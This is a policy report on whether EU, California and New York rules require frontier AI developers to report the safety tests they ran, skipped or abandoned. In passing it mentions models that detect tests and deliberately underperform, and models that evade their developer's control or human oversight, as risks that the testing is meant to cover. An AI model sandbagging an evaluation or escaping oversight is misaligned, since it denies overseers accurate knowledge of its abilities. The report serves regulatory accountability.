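# Legal duties to report what frontier AI safety testing covered and left out

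## Which laws apply, and what an omitted test is

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and governments have begun to require them to report on that testing. The European Union (EU) has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since the start of 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) starts to apply on 1 January 2027.

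None of these rules requires a developer to hand over a full list of the tests it did not run. The Code comes closest, because a company that has signed it must explain certain omissions to the EU regulator, such as releasing a model that no outside evaluator has tested. The two state laws require a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out, but neither explicitly requires a list of the tests it skipped, cut short or never thought of.

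### What an evaluation is, and how one goes missing

A safety evaluation is a test that a developer runs to judge risk by finding out what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when someone pushes it. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, gives as examples question-and-answer sets, longer practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming (testers attack the model as a hostile user would) and human uplift studies (researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help).

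Test results depend heavily on the test conditions. A model may refuse a request with its safeguards on but answer it with them off. With web access, other software and plenty of computing power, it may complete tasks that it cannot complete alone. The statement that a company "tested for biological risk" therefore leaves open which versions of the model it tested and under what conditions. Coverage means the risks, model versions and conditions of use that the evaluations included.

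Gaps in coverage come about in four ways, and an invented example of each may help:

- A developer never plans the test. It has tests for help with biological weapons and for hacking, but nobody has designed one for whether the model would deceive the people overseeing it.
- The developer plans the test and does not run it. The safety team schedules an uplift study with volunteers, the launch date moves forward, and the model goes on sale before the first volunteer arrives.
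- The developer stops the test early. Outside red-teamers expect a month with the model and lose access after a week.
- The developer runs the test and leaves it out of the report. The team gets an alarming score from a version without safeguards, then publishes only the score of the version on sale.

None of these is necessarily misconduct. A developer may drop a planned test because a better one has replaced it, or stop a test early because the model has already shown the ability in question. Under the Code's recitals, signatories need not repeat assessments that still fit the model's risks. A regulator would therefore learn fairly little from a list of missing tests without the reasons for the omissions.

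A statute cannot sensibly require a company to list every test it did not think of, because the number of such tests has no limit. Legislators can instead specify in advance what testing must cover, so that omissions can be identified. The Code requires each signatory to first identify the risks of its model, including a set of risks that every signatory must consider, and then evaluate the model for each one. In California and New York, the developer defines the scope itself in a document called a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits the gravest risks.

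### Three separate duties

A legislature can impose any of three duties without the others: to test, to report the tests done, and to state and justify the tests not done. Discussions of these laws tend to conflate these duties, but most questions about omissions depend on which of them the law imposes.

The Code contains the firmest duty to test. Signatories commit to running "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for every systemic risk they have identified, including open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Neither state statute names a test that a developer must run. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, so any obligation to run a particular test comes from what the company promised in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any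 particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess, limit and manage catastrophic risks.

All three instruments require developers to report the tests they ran. Signatories of the Code must give the regulator all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, while large developers under the state laws must publish summaries of the assessments they conducted under their frameworks. A reporting duty on its own requires the least from the company that tested least, because a developer that ran two thin assessments has only those two to summarise.

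Only the Code requires companies to state and justify tests they did not do, and only in some cases. In its report to the regulator, a signatory must justify using no independent outside evaluator, or excusing a model from some requirements because it is no riskier than an earlier model already accepted as safe. Once a model is on the market, signatories must also review their own safety framework at least once a year, including any departures from it and the reasons for them. The chapter's reporting measures do not require a company to state and justify every test it planned and then dropped. The two state laws have no equivalent duties, but both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Whether silence about a skipped test could amount to such a statement is a question of interpretation.

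### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different purposes, and heavier duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". Systemic risks are large-scale and, according to the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act also uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

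The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, yet they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

The Code, published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, is a tool for meeting the Act's duties. According to the European Commission's (2025) *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. A company that does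 not adhere to the Code must still meet all the Act's requirements and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means.

Signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. They may redact only what national security law requires. They publish a summarised version only where necessary.

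The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives three dates for the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so until then an older model can be on the European market without its provider owing the full set of duties.

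### Who has signed

The Commission's list, as it stood on 9 September 2026, has 21 names:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Providers that neither build nor intend to build a model with systemic risk may choose whether to sign that chapter, and the Commission's list does not show which of these smaller companies did.

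Meta is the most notable company that has not signed the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign, and it still had not signed in September 2026. Neither had the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta did accept a different European code in 2026, but that code is about telling the public which content AI has produced and does not cover safety testing (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

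### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Coverage under the state laws depends on the size of the model and the size of the company, not on whether the company has signed anything. The California and New York statutes define both sizes in nearly identical words. California's text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. New York's is in the bill that the New York State Senate printed as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeals the version that the legislature passed in 2025 and replaces it with a new article.

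Both state laws define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model can fall under the EU's presumption but outside both state laws. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

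A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a small laboratory can count as large because of its parent's revenue. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller ones publish a more basic notice, which includes items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses but need not mention testing.

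Catastrophic risk is narrower than the everyday phrase. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
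- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Both statutes exclude harm from information that was already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A test of whether a model can sway voters, for example, measures none of the dangers the statutes list, so a developer that leaves it out omits nothing that either law covers. The EU's category of systemic risk is not limited to single incidents or a count of deaths, so a signatory that identified the risk might still have to run that test.

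SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom convened an expert group, and its June 2025 report became the basis for a bill centred on transparency. Opponents then won further cuts, which the Assembly committee listed: the revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, the requirement for independent audits was removed, and confidential summaries replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use. Newsom approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

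California's frontier AI law requires a developer to post a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card, the description of a model and its testing that many developers already publish, can serve as that report. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company requires no public report. A large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

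Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires a public transparency report and internal-use summaries for a state office, which in New York is a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. In both states the summaries are due every three months by default. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The New York office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. California's statute gives its emergency office no comparable power over transparency reports, so of the two states, only New York could require developers to disclose skipped tests without a new law.

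| Instrument | Covered developers | Reader | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | AI Office; public summary where necessary | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
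| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; testing summaries only from those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services for internal-use summaries | 1 January 2027 |

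## Full reports to a regulator under the EU Code of Practice

The Code's drafters put most of the detail about testing into the Model Report, which is confidential, so a company can report things it could not safely publish. A full account of a biological weapons test may help someone make a weapon, and transcripts of successful attacks on a model's safeguards show readers how to repeat them. Companies leave such material out of public summaries, so the public cannot tell whether a paragraph on biological risk describes two months of work or one afternoon. A regulator that has the results, some transcripts and an account of the testers' time and access is much more likely to notice that something is missing.

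In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that the AI Office "will receive unique information about their risk management procedures and results", and they wanted it to use that knowledge in dealings with other governments. They did not argue that full reports would reveal gaps that a public summary conceals, so that argument has to rest on what the reports contain.

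The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, the measurable targets that many voluntary codes use to judge whether a company has met its commitments. The drafters had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". The AI Office therefore judges the quality of a company's testing largely from the company's own account of it.

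### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must draw up technical documentation covering the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents of this documentation. Under the Code's matching provision, Measure 10.1, the evaluation part is a detailed description of the evaluations the company conducted, with their strategies and results.

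Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep documentation for the AI Office unless the model has systemic risk. A company that lets anyone download one of the most capable models therefore owes the AI Office the same documentation as a company that keeps its model private.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four. Providers must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model digitally and physically. CSET calls the Act relatively vague on how providers should do this. The Code's chapter on safety and security is largely meant to supply that detail.

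As worded, Article 53 covers testing that took place, and the AI Office sees the file only if it asks. The Commission could require more in the file without a new statute, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI through delegated acts (secondary legislation) in response to technological developments. It might require a list of tests that a provider planned but abandoned. Providers could object that an abandoned test is not a technological development, so the Commission would probably have to argue that testing methods have changed so much that the current Annex XI requirements no longer give it a usable picture of testing.

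### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code fixes some of the coverage in advance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four "specified" systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, and a signatory must identify all four for every model with systemic risk:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use such weapons or materials, or makes the result much worse.
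- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

For each identified risk, the company must gather outside information, run evaluations, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. A signatory that ran no evaluation for manipulation would therefore be breaking its commitments, even if it thought the danger was small, unless a previous assessment still applied to the model.

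The compulsory list went beyond what many companies were doing when the Code appeared. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. They list possible risks of five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), drawing on examples such as major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. They then decide which of these stem from their model and count as systemic. They must describe this process to the AI Office and justify the risks they select, but nothing expressly requires them to list the risks they reject.

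A company can supply that list anyway. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. In *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the developer commits to describing in its model cards the specific risks it considered and why it included or excluded them. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with the Code.

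The sample also shows how a company might narrow one of the compulsory risks. Its danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expected them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to obtain. A real company that adopted this threshold would probably do little testing for either. The AI Office could read the reasons and would have good grounds to dispute them, since the Code's definition covers all four kinds of weapon.

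### How thorough the tests must be

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations that suit both the model and the risk, but it does not make any single type of test compulsory. Appendix 3 sets the quality standards, several of which apply directly to tests that a company might cut short or run under favorable conditions.

One standard concerns elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do. A model can look harmless because testers did not try hard enough or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed, so signatories must use techniques that minimise both possibilities. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario and give it tools similar to those it will have in real use. If a criminal group could connect a model to hacking software and let it run for a day, multiple-choice questions about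 hacking do not meet the standard.

The testers also need proper access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Many companies keep a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. The evaluations must also measure how well the safeguards withstand attacks, to the extent that the company relies on them in judging the model safe.

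Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and methods. A company that allowed its team ten days would not automatically fail the standard, but it would have to explain the shorter period if the AI Office asked. Teams must also have enough computing power to repeat their tests, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.

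For each systemic risk, the company must use qualified evaluators in addition to its own staff. These evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and otherwise free from its control.

The standards in Appendix 3 apply to the full assessment, which a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. These evaluations need not meet the same standards. If the results are worrying, the signatory must widen its assessment or start a full one.

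### What the Model Report contains

The report first describes the model, its expected uses, and the versions on the market or in use, including how their risks and safeguards differ (Measure 7.1). Under Measure 7.2, the company must then justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, stating what safety margin it allowed and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Measure 7.5 adds information about wider changes in the risk landscape, such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning humans find harder to read.

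Measure 7.3 holds the evidence. Its first part has eight points:

| Point | What the company must report |
|---|---|
| (a) | How it looked for systemic risks of the five broad types |
| (b) | Its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products |
| (c) | The results of its modelling of how harm could come about |
| (d) | The systemic risks it found, with estimates, and a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited |
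| (e) | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, methods, scoring and elicitation, and comparisons with human performance and across versions and settings |
| (f) | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| (g) | The access and other resources that internal teams and outside evaluators received |
| (h) | A justification, if the company treats the model as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one |

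The remaining parts cover the safety measures and their limitations, the security measures, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Point (e) would rule out the clearest kind of concealment, where a company gets an alarming score from a version without safeguards but reports only the better score from the version on sale. This would break the company's commitment because the alarming score plainly helps to explain the risk. Point (d) makes the omission even harder to defend, since the company has to compare results with and without safeguards.

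The scoring rule can also change the result. If a model completes eight of the ten steps in a cyberattack exercise, a company that counts only complete attacks records a failure, while a company that gives credit for each step records 80 per cent. A reader who sees only the headline score cannot tell which rule the company used, but the AI Office can check whether the rule makes sense for the tasks.

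Random samples let the AI Office check the scores against what the model did. Testers might have recorded a refusal as an inability, for example, or a software fault might have stopped the model halfway through its task. If one transcript in ten contains such an error, five random transcripts have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, and the AI Office would need 29 for a 95 per cent chance. The Code requires the company to send a sufficiently large number of further samples on request. The company must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, whether or not the random draw picked it.

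Point (g) is the most likely to reveal a test that stopped early. A company whose outside red-teamers lost access early should have to report that, because Appendix 3.5 lists time among the resources the company must give them. The company can also have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office. A regulator should prefer this, since a company that ended its testers' access early has an interest in describing that access generously.

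### Omissions that a signatory must explain

Under Measure 7.4, a signatory can justify using no independent outside evaluator on only two grounds. One is that the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already accepted as safe. The other is that the signatory searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

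A company that used outside evaluators must explain why it chose them and attach any available reports, as far as confidentiality and the evaluators' control over publication allow. The wording leaves a small gap, because the duty to use outside evaluators applies to each systemic risk, but Measure 7.4 requires a justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved". A company that hired one for cyberattacks but none for manipulation might claim it had nothing to justify. The AI Office would probably notice, because the account of evaluators' access under point (g) would include nothing on manipulation.

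A company that relies on a similarly safe model must show under point (h) of Measure 7.3 that the older model qualifies as a reference and that the new one is no riskier in the relevant respects. The AI Office can therefore see why the company skipped some of the usual testing and ask whether the comparison holds.

The yearly review in Measure 1.3 covers any departures from the company's own framework and the reasons for them. The company must do the review earlier if it has reason to believe that its framework or its compliance has materially weakened. If the departures could recur, the company must also plan how to correct them.

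The AI Office does not automatically receive this explanation. Under Measure 1.4, signatories send it the framework and any updates, unredacted and within five business days of confirming them, but the measure does not mention the review. A company that skipped a promised test could therefore write an honest explanation and keep it in its files until the AI Office asked for it.

### A test considered and dropped

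A cancelled internal test can fall outside all of these duties. Suppose managers cancel a planned uplift study with volunteers because the launch is now earlier, but the company still runs question-and-answer tests and red-teaming for biological risk, hires an outside evaluator, and completes its Model Report.

The cancelled study produced no results, so point (e) does not apply to it. An outside evaluator took part, so Measure 7.4 requires no justification. The Code requires only a high-level description of a company's processes in its framework, so the framework probably did not commit the company to this particular study, and the company has no departure to record. Its Model Report can therefore meet every specific reporting requirement without mentioning that the study was ever scheduled.

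The AI Office might still learn of the omission. The company must justify its safety margin, which has to account for limitations in the assessment, including the chance that the tests understated the model's abilities. An honest company would probably mention in that justification that it has no data from studies with human volunteers. An expert at the AI Office could also notice that the list of biological tests includes no such study and ask why. If studies with volunteers have become part of the state of the art for this risk, their absence may breach Measure 3.2 however well the company explains it.

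Full reports are most useful to a reader who already knows what a complete set of tests includes. The AI Office will see reports from several developers, so it can learn this by comparing them. If four companies ran volunteer studies for models of similar ability and the fifth did not, the omission would be easy to see. The public may never be able to make that comparison, since it may have only short summaries or none at all.

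Tests that the company began and abandoned are a harder case, and the Code has no specific rule for them. If their partial results bear on the risk, point (e) covers them on any natural reading. A company might reply that a faulty or unfinished evaluation doesn't help anyone understand the model. This will sometimes be true, but at other times it will be an excuse for discarding an unwelcome score.

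The Code goes further on security. Appendix 4 lists protective measures, such as encrypting a model's parameters, and a company that departs from them must justify its alternative in the Model Report. The Code has no comparable list of tests, and one might have gone out of date within a year or two because methods change quickly. But even a short list of expected methods for each of the four compulsory risks would allow the same approach. Companies could use other methods but would have to explain why.

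### Records, deadlines and the public summary

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a second set of documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, which they hand over only on request. These include a detailed description of their evaluations, with strategies and results. The AI Office could use them to investigate a model long after its release, if an incident or a former employee gives it reason to question the original testing.

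Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment. A decision to cancel a volunteer study would arguably count, so this is the most promising place in the Code to find a dropped test. But companies need not collect the information in one place and may assemble it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year retention rule comes before this part of the measure, and no separate retention period follows it. A company might therefore have detailed records of the tests it ran but only scattered emails about one it cancelled.

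The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release it, so the regulator may discover a gap only once people are using the model. Under Measure 7.7, a company can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. During the delay, the AI Office has an interim report with the company's justification for proceeding and its account of changes in the risk landscape, but not the evaluation results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports.

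The AI Office can learn about problems earlier through informal contact. The European Commission (2025) encouraged companies, in its guidelines on the scope of providers' obligations, to cooperate closely with the AI Office while a model is still in training. Because the guidelines treat this cooperation as informal, its usefulness will vary by company.

The Commission was also lenient for the first year of the new rules. According to its questions and answers on the Code, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when enforcement with fines began. A company that left a justification out of a report during the first year could have expected help completing it, so the earliest reports are a poor guide to how strictly the AI Office will judge later ones.

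The public receives much less than the regulator. When Measure 10.2 calls for a published summary of the Model Report, the signatory may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safety measures, but it need not mention a departure from the framework or the lack of an outside evaluator. The Code requires no summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

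### Secrecy and discretion

CSET objected that these limits significantly reduce public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The criticism is fair, even though confidentiality makes full reports possible. Dangerous technical details have to stay secret, but disclosing that a company could find no outside evaluator for biological risk would not help anyone make a weapon. The Code could require companies to publish their omissions and reasons in general terms while keeping the test materials confidential. Outsiders currently cannot check whether signatories explain omissions properly or whether the AI Office challenges those that do not.

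Despite this secrecy, independent researchers could run a test that a company had skipped and publish the result. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of these researchers free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company generally cannot block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, and it must not retaliate against researchers who follow the conditions. However, the company chooses the researchers under criteria that it writes, and it does not have to give this access for a similarly safe or safer model.

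Because the reports are secret, nobody else can question them if the AI Office's staff lack the time or expertise to do so. When the Code came out in July 2025, the drafting chairs praised the AI Office's staff but thought there were far too few of them, and complained that urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. They backed a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

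Another objection is that words such as "appropriate" and "relevant" leave companies too much choice. But the Code's glossary (Samwald et al.) defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so a company could not defend a limited test just because it was cheap. The recitals do allow less scrutiny where the risk is lower, and smaller companies may give less detail in their reports. A signatory that claims its method is best practice or state of the art must be able to show its reasons on request.

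The Code's glossary does not define "relevant", the word that determines which results reach the AI Office. The company makes the first judgement, and the AI Office cannot dispute the omission of a result it does not know about. However, the documentation required under Measure 10.1 must describe the evaluations conducted under the Code, not only the relevant ones. The AI Office can request this documentation and compare it with the Model Report to see which results the company left out. This comparison takes staff time and will not reveal anything about tests that were never run.

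Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees the requirement to set thresholds in advance as a safeguard, because a company cannot then quietly relax its tolerance just before a launch. A company can still revise its framework if it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office. The safeguard therefore depends on whether someone at the AI Office compares the two versions.

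### What a non-signatory must show

A company that has not signed the Code does not owe the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format. The European Commission describes the Code as guidance that creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. Under Article 53, the Commission assesses such a company's alternative means of compliance, unless the company follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard adopted to support the law. Among developers of the most capable models, this mainly applies to Meta, if it places a model with systemic risk on the European market. xAI signed the safety chapter, so it has the same evaluation commitments as full signatories.

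Under the guidelines, a company that has not signed the Code must report the measures it has taken to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. It may do this with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. The European Commission also expects proactive reporting from every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed. It warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

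A thorough gap analysis could expose some omissions more directly than a signatory's report does. A company that allowed five days for testing, or used no outside evaluators for one of the four compulsory risks, would have to compare that with the Code's standard and explain why its approach was still adequate. The comparison covers measures, however, so it could leave out a single cancelled test, as a Model Report can. The Commission also offers the gap analysis only as an example, and a company may choose another way to show that its approach is adequate.

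The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of their commitments. Its guidelines reserve the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, and Article 53 also links the presumption to those standards. Under this presumption, regulators assume that a company complies with the Act. A signatory with a complete Model Report may not have that protection, so it may still have to answer for inadequate testing under the Act. CSET, by contrast, wrote that adherence to the Code does bring the presumption.

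The choice of whether to sign the Code need not be permanent. According to the European Commission, a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity throughout the EU, and harmonised standards will eventually replace the Code as the main route to compliance.

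## Public summaries under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Under the two state laws, a large developer publishes an account of its testing on its website, where anyone, including rivals, can read it. The state does not choose the tests, so what readers learn depends largely on the developer's framework and on how it summarises its assessments.

### The case for leaving the tests to developers

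Tests of AI models go out of date faster than legislatures can amend statutes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that language models could barely write at a preschooler's level five years earlier, but that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. If California had written a language test into law in 2020, companies would soon have had to run a test that every serious model passed. When the law names no tests, companies can adopt a better method as soon as someone invents it.

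Governor Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". But he mainly objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so his message only indirectly supports letting companies choose their own tests.

The expert group he then convened gave similar advice about the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. In the passages that the Assembly committee quotes, the group recommended that policymakers be able to update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the metrics.

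Developers also know more about their models than anyone else does. The group compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and argued that policymakers and outside experts should have access to what AI companies know about their models' risks. This is a good argument for making companies publish their results. It is a weaker argument for making them report omitted tests, because the tobacco companies hid research they had done, whereas an AI developer can avoid having results to hide by not running the test.

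In the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislature said that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It therefore called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

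A mandatory rule also protects the more candid companies, because when reporting is voluntary, a developer that publishes an unflattering result can look more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. The Assembly committee similarly noted that model cards (also called system cards) vary so much in detail that some models can seem safer than others when they are not.

Public reports also let journalists and customers compare developers and ask about missing tests, whereas under the EU Code only the AI Office can reliably do so. The reports must be detailed enough for this, which depends on how the states define what developers must publish.

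### The framework

Section 22757.12(a) of California's law and section 1421(1) of New York's list the same ten topics for a large developer's frontier AI framework. The developer must describe how it:

- draws on national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
- sets and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards based on those assessments;
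- reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) from tampering and theft;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
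- uses internal governance to make sure that these processes happen;
- assesses and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Several of these topics concern testing, but none requires a particular test. For example, a developer might set its biological threshold at "substantial help to a person with basic laboratory training who wants to make a weapon" and then decide for itself whether written questions are enough to show that a model falls below it or whether it needs a laboratory study with people. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties but does not have to use any.

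The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that promises a volunteer study before every launch breaks the law if it skips one, but it could skip the same study with little risk if it had promised only "evaluations appropriate to the model". Customers and researchers may push for more specific promises.

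Both states require a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is the closest either state comes to making a company explain publicly why it dropped a test, and it applies only if the test was in the framework and its removal counts as material. A company could remove a promised test, release a model the next day and publish its explanation four weeks later. Until then, readers would be comparing its transparency report with an outdated framework. Neither statute settles whether a developer may rely on a changed framework before publishing it.

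### The transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report before or at the same time as it releases the model. Releasing the model to a few selected customers counts as deployment. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not, so a company can bring in testers before publishing the report.

Every large developer must include summaries of four things in the report:

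- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

The reports have no common format because both states accept a system card as the report, even though both legislatures found a need for standardised disclosure. One developer may put the four summaries on a single page, and another may spread them through a long technical document. Two developers can also report that their models fell below their thresholds for cyberattacks when one company's threshold is much higher than the other's.

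### What "summaries" and "conducted" leave out

Neither law defines a summary or sets a minimum length. Unlike the EU Code, they do not expressly require developers to report methods, scoring or random samples. They also do not expressly require developers to state how long testers had, which versions of the model they tested, or whether safeguards were on.

How much detail the laws require is therefore debatable. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online forum post, thought the law probably requires sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk, but said this would depend on how the state implemented it. That seems about right. A single sentence saying the company "assessed the model and found it safe" would hardly summarise an assessment, but it is hard to say how much more a developer must write.

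The word "conducted" limits the duty to tests that took place, and "pursuant to" limits it further to tests run under the framework. If a researcher informally tries a new test and gets a worrying result, the company could argue that it was not an assessment under the framework and leave it out of the summary.

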